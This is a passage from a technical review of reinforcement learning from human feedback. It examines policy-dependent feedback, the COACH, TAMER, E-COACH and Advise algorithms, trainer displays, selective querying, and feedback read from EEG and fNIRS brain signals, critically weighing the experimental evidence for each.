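Each dog made three trips, and its behaviour was programmed in advance. How it behaved on the first two trips depended on the condition, but on the third trip every dog was "alright". The researchers compared responses to the first step of the third trip, which was the same move from the same tile in every case.

| Condition | First two trips | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
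|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Steady | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Degrading | Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

Responses in the improving condition differed significantly from those in both the steady and degrading conditions (p < 0.01), which did not differ significantly from each other. So the sign of the feedback depended on the dog's history. The large standard deviations mean that people in the same condition often disagreed. MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how many people took part.

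A larger study found a similar effect in ratings of whole games. *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment* (Ramesh, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports six experiments with 900 participants in total. People watched a recording of an agent playing an Atari game, rated it from 1 to 5, and then rated a second recording of a moderately skilled agent. In Pong, Beam Rider and Breakout, people who saw a beginner first rated the moderate agent higher than people who saw a moderate agent first, and people who saw an expert first rated it lower.

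Ramesh and colleagues call this a *contrast effect* and treat it as an error of judgement, like those psychologists have found in Olympic scoring. Their participants rated finished games rather than coaching a learner, so some policy dependence may come from perception rather than teaching strategy. In Pong, the effect appeared with recordings from 40% and 60% of the way through an agent's training, but not from 80%. When Ramesh and colleagues simulated trainers who increasingly underrated an agent because of its past performance, the agent's performance in Atari games fell by up to 98%.

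Evidence also suggests that trainers give less feedback partly because the agent is doing well. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues had people train TAMER agents to play Tetris. One version of the agent was designed to choose worse moves whenever its trainer gave feedback less often. Its trainers gave more feedback overall, which fatigue alone would not explain. In another experiment, 27 people knew they were teaching an agent, and 30 believed they were criticising a recording of one. The difference in roles had little effect on how often people gave feedback, although Knox and colleagues had mostly expected the teachers to cut back sharply once the agent was playing reasonably well.

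### Feedback as advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback measures an action's *advantage*, which is how much better it is than the agent's average behaviour in that state:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Suppose a robot can take a short route to its dock (worth 10), take a long route (worth 6), or stay in a corner (worth 0). The feedback for each choice depends on what the robot usually does.

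| Usual behaviour | V | Staying in the corner | Long route | Short route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in the corner | 0 | 0 | +6 | +10 |
| Long route | 6 | −6 | 0 | +4 |
| Short route | 10 | −10 | −4 | 0 |

The last column shows praise fading as the robot adopts the best route. The long route gets praise while it is an improvement, and criticism once the robot can do better. Behaviour analysts recommend both patterns to people who train with rewards, along with giving more praise for larger improvements.

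The dog experiment supports only part of this proposal. The "alright" dog corresponds to the long route, so advantage predicts positive feedback for the improving dog, roughly zero for the steady one and negative feedback for the degrading one. People did praise the improving dog, but they punished the steady dog at least as much as the degrading one. They seem to have judged the dog partly against its past behavior and partly against the route they wanted it to take.

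### The COACH update

If feedback already measures advantage, the agent can use it to change its policy directly, without fitting a reward function. MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), does this. In *actor-critic* methods, an actor chooses actions and a critic, which in COACH is a person, estimates how much better or worse they turned out than expected.

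The policy has adjustable parameters θ and gives a probability π(s, a) to each action. After feedback f, the update is

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which changing θ most quickly raises the probability of the action. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence (f = 0) changes nothing. The agent gets more feedback on actions it takes often, and dividing by π(s, a) corrects for this.

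Suppose a robot chooses between left and right using one preference number for each. Both numbers start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. With α = 0.5, one "good" for going left changes the preferences to 0.25 and −0.25, which raises the probability of going left to 0.62. A second "good" raises it to 0.71. The increases get smaller as the probability gets closer to 1.

The update follows from the *policy gradient theorem*, which gives the direction in θ that increases the agent's expected return. If the average feedback for each action is Q^π(s, a), COACH moves in that direction on average, even if the trainer subtracts an amount that depends only on the state, such as V^π(s), which gives the advantage. A trainer who adds the same praise to every action in a state therefore doesn't bias this basic update, but does make individual updates noisier.

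MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. This assumes that the trainer's feedback equals the advantage on average. Calculating the advantage exactly requires knowing the agent's policy, which the trainer can only estimate by watching the agent.

### Training a TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose to go forward, go backward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. The trainer, one of the researchers, used a Nintendo Wii controller to send feedback of +1, +4 or −1.

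A version called Real-time COACH allows for the trainer's reaction time by linking each press to what the robot saw and did six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier. It also uses an eligibility trace to spread some of the credit further back. For +1 and −1, the trace keeps 95% of its strength at each step, so about 36% remains after 20 steps (0.66 seconds). For +4, it keeps 99.99%, so 83% remains after a minute. The trainer can therefore use +1 to praise what the robot just did and +4 to praise a long sequence of actions.

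The robot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes:

- **Push–pull:** approach a pink ball when it is far away, and back off when it is near
- **Hide:** back off from the ball when it is near, and turn away when it is far
- **Ball following:** go to the ball
- **Alternate:** go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder
- **Cylinder navigation:** go to the cylinder

For the last of these, the trainer used luring, a method from animal training. The robot first learned to follow the ball. The trainer then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and reinforced the whole approach with a single +4. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

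With the same image features, TAMER learned the first three behaviours but not the last two, and it tended to forget old behaviours when it learned new ones. MacGlashan and colleagues showed how this can happen. They taught the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid presses, and to move forward when it saw the cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed, but after they praised it once for staying, it moved forward.

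The praise was weaker than the model had predicted, so the model lowered its prediction. Suppose the predictions are 4 for staying and 3.5 for moving forward, and a single press counts as 1. With a step size of 0.1, the prediction for staying falls to 3.7 after one press and 3.43 after two, which is below the 3.5 for moving forward. In COACH, by contrast, any praise for an action makes the agent more likely to choose it.

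The comparison is informative about forgetting, but it favours COACH in other ways. The trainer helped to develop COACH and used the kinds of feedback it was designed for. TAMER also had no equivalent of the long trace, so we can't tell from its failure with the lure whether feedback measures advantage.

### What a state model learns from advantage

The advantages in a state, weighted by how often the agent takes each action, always average to zero:

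Σ π(s, a) A^π(s, a) = Σ π(s, a) Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) = 0

The sums run over the actions, and the result is 0 because V^π(s) is defined as this average of Q^π(s, a). Suppose an agent receives such feedback and uses least squares to fit a model whose only input is the state it acted in. As feedback accumulates, the model's predictions approach the average feedback in each state, which is 0 everywhere, so the agent learns nothing from them about what to do.

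The model can learn something if the agent attaches the feedback to the next state instead. Suppose a robot stands at a fork. Left leads to the dock, worth 10, and right leads to a dead end, worth 0. Reaching either one ends the run.

| Chance of going left | V at the fork | Feedback for left | Feedback for right | Average at the fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | +5 | −5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | +1 | −9 | 0 |
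| 0.99 | 9.9 | +0.1 | −9.9 | 0 |

A model of the current state learns 0 for the fork in every row. A model of the next state learns a positive number for the dock and a negative one for the dead end, so a robot that looks one step ahead goes left. The two numbers always differ by 10, because subtracting V lowers both by the same amount.

This works because the robot can enter each end state from only one place. On the ring of three cells, where the trainer wants a clockwise patrol, it fails. Suppose a clockwise move is worth 1 and an anticlockwise move 0, and the robot goes clockwise with probability p in every cell. The advantages are 1 − p and −p. The robot enters each cell clockwise a fraction p of the time and anticlockwise the rest, so the average feedback on arrival is

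p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0

The model of the next state therefore also learns nothing, however well or badly the robot currently patrols.

A transition signal is a more natural match for advantage, which can also be written as

A^π(s, a) = E[r + γV^π(s′) − V^π(s)]

On a step without a task reward, this is the expected discounted value of the next state minus the value of the current state. It has the same form as potential-based shaping with V^π as the potential. TAMER's 2008 model of state changes can approximate it when γ is close to 1 and V^π is roughly a weighted sum of the features. The weights still have to change as the agent improves, because V^π depends on the current policy.

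Real feedback is not pure advantage, so a state model would not learn values of exactly 0. In the dog experiment, the steady dog's usual first step received −18.3 on average. A model of the current state would therefore learn a negative value for the starting tile, although the trainers were objecting to the route.

### Three kinds of feedback, one algorithm

A designer can't know beforehand whether a trainer will give rewards, mark correct actions or praise improvement. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) studied whether COACH would learn from all three. They found that the original version can settle on a poor policy because it does not discount later feedback, as if γ were 1. In their example, going left gives 4 and then 10, while going right gives 10 immediately. Going right is better when γ is below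 0.6, but COACH still learns to go left.

Their version, *episodic COACH* or E-COACH, multiplies the feedback at step t of each run by γᵗ. Its trace starts at 0 in each run and does not fade. Shah and colleagues prove that it converges with each kind of feedback:

- **Reward.** Because the trace does not fade, each action gets credit for all later rewards, and their discounted sum is on average Q^π. The update therefore follows the policy gradient, like the standard algorithm REINFORCE, and leads to a local optimum or a *saddle point*, where the gradient is also zero.
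- **Policy.** The trainer gives 1 when the agent takes the action the trainer would have chosen, and 0 otherwise. Treated as a reward, this is highest for an agent that always does what the trainer wants.
- **Advantage.** Each action also gets credit for later advantages, but these average to zero. Only the action's own advantage remains, which again gives the policy gradient.

The zero average that makes advantage useless to a model of the current state thus makes it safe to spread over earlier actions.

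The proof for policy feedback sums a value of 1 per step over infinitely many steps, so it applies to a task that continues after the goal. If docking ends the run, policy feedback is vulnerable to the same positive circuits as other praise, such as shuttling between squares 5 and 6.

The factor γᵗ is also awkward for a human trainer. At γ = 0.9, a press on the 50th step of a run changes the policy less than 1% as much as the same press on the first step. A trainer who wants to correct the agent's behavior near the end of a long task would need to press many times or start the run nearer the end.

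### Feedback as a label for the right action

Advise, which Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013, treats each press as a noisy statement that an action is right or wrong. It assumes that the trainer is correct with probability C. If an action in a state has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is a good action is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, the probability is 0.8 when "right" outnumbers "wrong" by one, 0.94 when it does so by two and 0.98 by three. With C = 0.5, the trainer is guessing and the probability is always 0.5. The agent can multiply this probability by the one from a policy learned from the task's reward, then rescale the products to add up to 1.

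*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi et al., 2019) reports that Advise did better than other methods with simulated feedback because it allows for inconsistent feedback, and that a later study confirmed it is useful with human trainers. Advise also handles fading praise well, because the strength of a press doesn't matter and the count stays the same when the trainer stops pressing.

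Praise for improvement is more of a problem. If the trainer marks the robot's long route "right" five times because it beats staying in the corner, the trainer must then mark it "wrong" five times to bring the probability back to 0.5. The formula gives early and late labels equal weight, so C allows for random mistakes but not for a trainer whose standards rise over time.

Zhang and colleagues' 2021 survey also notes that some trainers praise correct actions and ignore wrong ones, while others punish wrong actions and ignore correct ones, so silence can mean either disapproval or approval. SABL, another method that treats feedback as evidence about the right action, estimates how often a trainer gives explicit praise or punishment. Cederborg and colleagues showed in 2015 that the meaning of silence depended on the instructions they gave trainers, so a designer can influence it.

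### Can TAMER follow a moving target?

In 2008, Knox and Stone called human reward functions "moving targets", so they recommended regression that gives more weight to recent examples. With a suitable step size or forgetting factor, such a model can track slow changes in a trainer's standards.

In principle, this also works for advantage feedback. Subtracting V^π(s) doesn't change which action is best in a state, so a myopic agent with up-to-date predictions would choose correctly. But keeping the predictions up to date is difficult because the agent gets new feedback only on actions it takes.

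Suppose the robot got +6 for the long route while it was still staying in the corner, and later +4 for the short route. Its model now ranks the long route first, because the two numbers come from different times. The robot goes back to the long route and gets −4. With a step size of 0.1, recency weighting lowers the predicted signal for the long route from 6 to 5, then 4.1, then 3.29, so the robot takes three bad trips before the short route ranks first.

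A trainer who gave exact advantages could also leave a TAMER agent stuck, because that trainer would never criticise what the agent always does, and a TAMER agent needs criticism before it will try something else. The people in the dog experiment did punish steady, mediocre behaviour, which would help a TAMER agent change.

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH, TAMER and Q-learning on a simulated grid of 8 by 5 cells, with 99 runs for each combination of algorithm and feedback. With feedback that marked correct actions, TAMER learned slightly faster than COACH, while Q-learning got stuck in loops that earned positive feedback. With advantage feedback, COACH did best. TAMER's median run caught up after about 10 episodes, but 29% of its runs never reached the goal in 100 episodes.

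That comparison is a weak test of TAMER because the simulation used a simplified version that summed the feedback instead of fitting a prediction to it. After each press, it added α × f to a stored number without first subtracting the current prediction. Early praise therefore stayed in the total until later criticism outweighed it, whereas recency-weighted regression gives more weight to recent feedback.

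Shah and colleagues used the 2008 version of TAMER, with its error term and state-change features, on a 10 by 10 grid. TAMER did badly with rewards, as expected of a myopic agent, and had some difficulty with advantage feedback. Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback, although MacGlashan and colleagues had found it unreliable with two of them. Shah and colleagues ran each algorithm only 10 times and used a different grid, so their results don't settle how much advantage feedback harms TAMER.

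### Measuring the drift

Ji and Chen found in two checks that GUIDE's trainers often gave very different ratings to similar short clips of behaviour. They used a pretrained image network to turn each clip into a list of numbers, then plotted similar clips close together and coloured them by rating. The plots showed the inconsistency less clearly for Bowling than for the two mazes. Ji and Chen also took eight clips of one trainer's agent in each task and paired each with the most similar clip from at least 100 time steps away.

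These plots show that ratings are inconsistent, but not that trainers' standards rise, because a trainer who moved the mouse carelessly would produce the same scatter. Pref-GUIDE provides better evidence of drift. It did well only with its 5-second window, and carelessness would affect comparisons within that window as much as comparisons across longer periods. This result still doesn't show whether trainers become stricter, respond to the agent's progress or change their minds about the task.

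The window was the same length for all 50 trainers, but Ji and Chen suggest setting it for each person during a warm-up period. The warm-up could also measure drift directly if the trainer rated a few recorded clips at the start and again after watching the agent improve. Lower ratings overall would suggest that the trainer's standards had risen, while changes in both directions would suggest noise.

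## How much feedback does it take, and how good is the result?

Training an agent by hand requires the trainer's time, button presses, and steps by the agent in its environment. The number of steps matters when each one can wear out or damage a robot. A warm-up that measures drift uses some of the trainer's time before the agent has learned anything.

Two agents can receive the same number of key presses over the same training time but take very different numbers of steps. Suppose a trainer presses a key once every four seconds for ten minutes, which makes 150 presses. A robot that acts every 1.5 seconds, as Nexi did for most of its actions, takes 400 steps in that time. A Mountain Car agent, which acts every 150 milliseconds, takes 4,000.

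The fairest comparison of feedback methods holds the scarcest resource fixed. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) fixed participants' time at 21 minutes per tool, split into seven three-minute rounds. One tool asked them to compare behaviours in pairs, and the other let them compare whole groups. Agents trained with the group tool earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for the pairwise tool. The group tool did better in seven of ten sessions, but if the tools were equally good, it would still do better in at least seven 17% of the time.

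### Counting what the model has to learn

In a grid with 30 squares and four actions, like the one in which people taught a simulated frog to find water, a table for a state signal, H(s), has 30 unknown numbers, and a table for a state-action signal, H(s, a), has 120. If each number takes one press, the state table needs 90 fewer presses. If each takes five, to average out the trainer's mistakes, it needs 450 fewer.

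Neither table has to be complete, because an agent only needs to rank the actions on the squares it visits. The frog's shortest route took 19 moves, so a trainer who corrects mistakes early can leave many of the 120 entries at 0.

The state table also needs a transition model. If the designer doesn't supply one, the agent has to learn the next square for each of the 120 state-action pairs. That brings the total to 150 unknowns, more than the state-action table has. But the agent observes a transition at every step, whether or not the trainer reacts, so the state table still requires fewer presses, though it takes more steps.

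With a step every 0.8 seconds, trying all 120 pairs once takes at least 96 seconds. One try per pair is enough if moves always succeed, but if they sometimes fail, as on the wet floor, the robot has to repeat them. Estimating a 20% chance of slipping to within about 10 percentage points takes 16 tries per pair, or 1,920 steps, which is about 26 minutes. The 90 presses that the state table saves would take only six minutes at one every four seconds. A designer can avoid wasting the trainer's time by letting the robot explore beforehand, or by programming in the fact that "right" has the same effect on nearly every square.

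Shared features reduce the number of weights a model must learn. Tetris has more than 2²⁰⁰ board positions, too many for a table, but Knox and Stone used 22 features, which needed only 22 weights. Because these features describe changes to the board, the same 22 weights cover every placement. An L-shaped piece has 34 possible placements, and learning separate weights for each would take 748. The four-to-one ratio in the grid therefore applies only to models that learn each action separately.

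A model can also share weights too widely. Suppose the grid is five squares by six, and the model adds up one weight for the row, one for the column and one for the action. This model has only 15 weights, but the action weights are the same on every square, so the agent prefers the same action everywhere. Giving each action its own row and column weights fixes this and raises the count to 44.

### A fast start in Tetris

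The 2008 Tetris study compared TAMER with programs that learned from the game's score. Five of its nine trainers knew artificial intelligence well, and the other four had no background in computer science. Each trainer practised on two agents before training the one used in the results. By the third game, these agents cleared about 66 lines on average.

| Method | Lines at game 3 | Lines at peak | Games to reach peak |
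|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| RRL-KBR | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | About 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy search | About 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | About 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

Policy iteration and the cross-entropy search showed no learning until game 100, and the genetic algorithm none until game 500.

Games vary greatly in length, however, so the number of games is an uneven measure of training. Each line removes ten blocks and each piece adds four, so clearing 66 lines takes about 165 pieces, while clearing 586,103 takes about 1.5 million. At one piece per second, that game would last 17 days. An agent that clears no lines fills the board within about 50 pieces, so 500 such games take at most about 25,000. TAMER's early lead is still large when measured in pieces, because its first three games took only a few hundred. The practice agents also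 add to the trainer's time, and the table leaves them out.

### Why did the Tetris agents stop improving?

A later experiment by Li, Whiteson and colleagues, in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, helps separate Knox and Stone's two explanations, the constant step size and the linear model. Their ordinary TAMER agents cleared an average of 926.5 lines after training. These agents had 46 features, including the depth of narrow gaps and the squares of other features. With squares, a linear model can treat a column of height 10 as more than twice as bad as one of height 5.

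These agents still learned by gradient descent after each new label, so the better result suggests that the features helped. But the trainers could also return to their agents over seven days, which may explain some or all of the improvement.

The trainers' expectations may also have limited how good the agent became. In the 2008 study, feedback rose until the third game and then fell sharply, although the games stayed about the same length. Most trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent any further.

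Knox and Stone wrote in 2009 that TAMER was the only Tetris learner of its kind that clearly did not "unlearn", meaning get much worse after its peak. They explained in a footnote that this was based on training by one of them, and not necessarily on the nine participants. The claim is weaker evidence of stability because an agent stops changing once its trainer stops, so it can't unlearn. One version of a rival program did unlearn. It reached about 42 lines in its third game, but got worse by the fifth and eventually played worse than random.

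The later experiment somewhat supports the claim, since average performance levelled off after about 600 placements instead of collapsing. But when a trainer stopped early, Li and colleagues kept using that agent's final score in the average, which would partly hide any decline.

### Good and bad trainers in Mountain Car

For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone tuned two versions of Sarsa(λ): Sarsa-3 to earn the most reward over 3 episodes, and Sarsa-20 to earn the most over 20. On average, agents trained by the 19 participants consistently beat Sarsa-3. Sarsa-20 eventually matched the human-trained agents, but they still earned more reward than either version over the full 20 episodes.

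Performance varied by trainer. Agents taught by the five best trainers consistently beat both versions of Sarsa, while agents taught by the five worst did somewhat worse than Sarsa-20. Knox and Stone chose these groups using the same runs they plotted, so luck probably exaggerates the gap. A background in computer science does not explain the gap, because the four trainers without one did as well as the other 15 or marginally better.

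The comparison also leaves out the episodes used to tune Sarsa. Knox and Stone tuned it over fifty or more rounds, changing one setting at a time and testing the results. Even with one 20-episode test per round, fifty rounds would take 1,000 episodes, compared with 20 for each human-trained agent. TAMER also has settings to choose, such as the step size and the delay density, so a designer facing a new task should count the tuning for both methods.

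### Combining the trainer's model with a coded reward

If a programmer can write a reward for the task, the agent can start with what a person taught it and then improve on that. Knox and Stone (2010) called this approach TAMER+RL and tested eight ways to do it in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*.

The experiments used Mountain Car, where the reward was −1 for each step before the goal. Each method was run at least 30 times with Sarsa(λ), for 500 episodes per run. Each agent had access to a finished model, Ĥ, from one of two trainers. One model had performed near the middle of the 19 from the earlier study, and the other had performed best.

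| How the agent used Ĥ | Effect on total reward |
|---|---|
| Added it to Q when choosing an action, with a fading weight | Best of the eight |
| Let TAMER choose the action, with a fading probability | Second best |
| Added it to the reward, with a fading weight | Better than Sarsa alone |
| Added it to Q for both choosing and learning, with a fixed weight | Better than Sarsa alone |
| Started Q at a multiple of Ĥ | Small and inconsistent gain |
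| Used the highest Ĥ in each state as a potential | Little effect |
| Added TAMER's preferred action as an extra option | Better with the best model, much worse with the typical one |
| Added Ĥ to the list of features | Worse than Sarsa alone |

In the best method, the agent picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + w × Ĥ(s, a), but learns Q from the task's reward alone. The weight w falls by 2% after each episode. Suppose Q is −100 for left and −98 for right, while Ĥ is 0.8 for left and −0.2 for right. If w starts at 10, the totals are −92 and −100, so the agent goes left, as the trainer would like. After 100 episodes, w is 1.3, and if Q and Ĥ are unchanged, the agent goes right. The trainer's opinion therefore guides early exploration, but the agent's later choices depend mainly on the task's reward.

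With the typical trainer's model, several methods beat both Sarsa and the TAMER agent in total reward and in reward over the last 100 episodes. Most methods that ended ahead of Sarsa stayed ahead even when Knox and Stone gave Sarsa 1,000 episodes. With the best trainer's model, only the two methods at the top of the table earned more total reward than the TAMER agent.

Adding Ĥ to the reward probably worked, despite the problem positive circuits cause for far-sighted agents, because each step carries a penalty. Ĥ was never above 1 in this experiment, so once the weight w is below 1, the total reward for every step is negative and no loop can have a positive total. Even a weight that starts at 10 falls below 1 after 114 episodes.

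Sarsa alone did best when its Q values started at 0, which is optimistic for a task with only negative rewards. The combined methods nearly always did better with pessimistic starting values of about −120. With optimistic values, an action's estimate could only fall when the agent tried it, so the trainer's preferred actions soon looked worse than ones the agent had never tried.

Knox and Stone suggested that potentials gave a weak result because human reinforcement mostly concerns which action is better in a given state, and contains little information about which states are better. They added that the trainers might have adapted to TAMER, which would not have used information about states. The result also depends on how they built the potential, which was the highest Ĥ in each state. If a trainer gives 1 for the right action everywhere, this potential is 1 in every state. Asking people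 to score the states themselves might have produced a more useful potential.

In the 2010 work, the person finished training the agent before reinforcement learning began. In later work, Knox and Stone let the agent learn from the person's feedback and a coded reward at the same time. They increased Ĥ's influence in situations where the person had recently given feedback, and let it fade when the feedback stopped.

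### Showing trainers how the agent is doing

Another approach is to help trainers give more useful feedback. In the experiment with 46 features, Li and colleagues tested two displays above the Tetris board. One showed how many lines the agent had cleared in each game. The other showed how uncertain the agent was about each placement, which they measured by the distance from the current board to the three most similar boards that had received feedback.

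The researchers recruited 70 people online and analysed data from the 51 who trained an agent properly. The table shows the increase in each measure compared with trainers who had no display.

| Display | Trainers | Time | Steps | Presses | Final lines per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | – | – | – | 926.5 |
| Past performance | 16 | 2.2 times more | 5.7 times more | 1.7 times more | 1,241.8 |
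| Uncertainty | 19 | 1.3 times more | 2.7 times more | 3.9 times more | 645.1 |

Both displays significantly increased the number of presses. The uncertainty display drew the most presses, but the agents trained with it cleared the fewest lines. The differences in lines cleared could be due to chance (p = 0.27 for the performance display and 0.24 for the uncertainty display, each compared with no display).

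Li and colleagues suspected that some people were pressing keys just to lower the uncertainty bar, which any press would do because the measure ignored what the feedback was. To test this, they simulated distracted trainers by adding random presses to the recorded feedback of people without a display, on some of the moves that had received none. With random presses on 25% of these moves, the agents' final performance and average uncertainty came close to those in the uncertainty group. Later in training, a higher rate matched the uncertainty better, as if people became more distracted once the agent stopped improving.

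The simulation shows that distraction could explain the result, but it doesn't prove that distraction was the cause. It also shows why the number of presses is a poor measure of how much a trainer has taught an agent.

### Asking only when learning stalls

An agent can also request help when it needs it, so the trainer doesn't have to watch all the time. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025) tested a rule called SPARQ on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube. The arm requested help if its performance got worse or had not improved for a set number of steps. It had to wait between requests and could make only a limited number of them.

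A program played the human and supplied the action to take when the arm asked for help. The experiment therefore tested when to ask for a correction, not when to ask for an evaluation.

| When the arm asked | Success rate | Share of budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% |
| When progress stalled (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% |
| Always | 100% | 26.6% |

SPARQ needed half as many questions as always asking, but asking at random did just as well with slightly fewer questions than SPARQ. Muraleedharan and Anamika attribute this to the task being simple, since the arm observed only the cube's position and many moments were about equally good times to ask. They report that SPARQ learned more steadily than random asking and spread its questions more evenly. Whether SPARQ's timing would save questions in a harder task remains to be tested.

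Counting questions also ignores differences in how hard they are to answer. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) addresses this in a study where people compared robot movements, with or without an explanation of what each question was for. Participants rated how easy the questions were and how well they understood the purpose of the questions, and the study also measured the learned reward.

### Reading feedback from the brain

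Brain signals could remove the need for presses, though somebody still has to watch the agent. When people see a mistake, their brains produce an *error-related potential*, a pattern that can be recorded with electrodes on the scalp, a method called electroencephalography (EEG).

In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained a neural network to estimate the probability p that a recording contained such a pattern. They added a multiple of 1 − p to the reward of a simulated arm, which had to move a can past four obstacles. For most people, the network was right 70–90% of the time, and at 80% it is as reliable as a trainer who presses the wrong key one time in five.

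In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with the brain signal. It succeeded in 54% with a detailed reward that experts had designed, and in none when it was rewarded only for success and penalized for collisions.

However, Kim and colleagues trained this arm by replaying signals from existing recordings of 12 people who had watched another robot. They do not explain how they matched a recorded response to what the simulated arm had just done. The experiment suggests that learning can work with a noisy signal of this kind, but in a live test people might also get bored, look away or respond to something else.

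The weight that worked best for the signal differed between two experiments that used the same recordings. In the first, it was 0.7, the largest of the three tested. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used a different arm task and the formula 0.5 − p, which gives a penalty when a mistake seems likely. Success rose from 22% without the signal to 37% at a weight of 0.3, but fell to 14% at 0.5. Kim and colleagues think the heavier weight amplified errors in the signal and made the arm too cautious. Results varied so much between runs that the best weight is uncertain, but a designer can't assume that a heavier weight is better.

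Another method, *functional near-infrared spectroscopy* (fNIRS), uses light to measure blood flow in the brain. It tolerates movement better than EEG, but the signal arrives 5 to 7 seconds late. In Mountain Car, the agent would take about 40 steps in that time. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, used fNIRS to record 25 people as they watched or controlled agents in three tasks. Their models' average F1 score was 0.67 for distinguishing good from bad behaviour and 0.46 for distinguishing three levels of behaviour. Adjusting a model with a small amount of data from the person it would be used on raised these scores by 17% and 41%.

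The models learned to predict whether the agent's behaviour was close to optimal, which isn't necessarily what the person thought of it. If someone missed a mistake, the recording still counted as a response to bad behaviour.

Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, then used recordings from 21 people to train a simulated robot arm. Adding the signal from these recordings to the arm's estimates of Q helped most. Using it to decide which past experiences to learn from helped a little, and adding it to the reward made almost no difference. Performance improved less when the researchers corrupted the signal, which is good evidence that the gains came from the recordings. The signal helped most at the start of training, and it did not improve learning if the arm first received it after its success rate had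 passed 20%.
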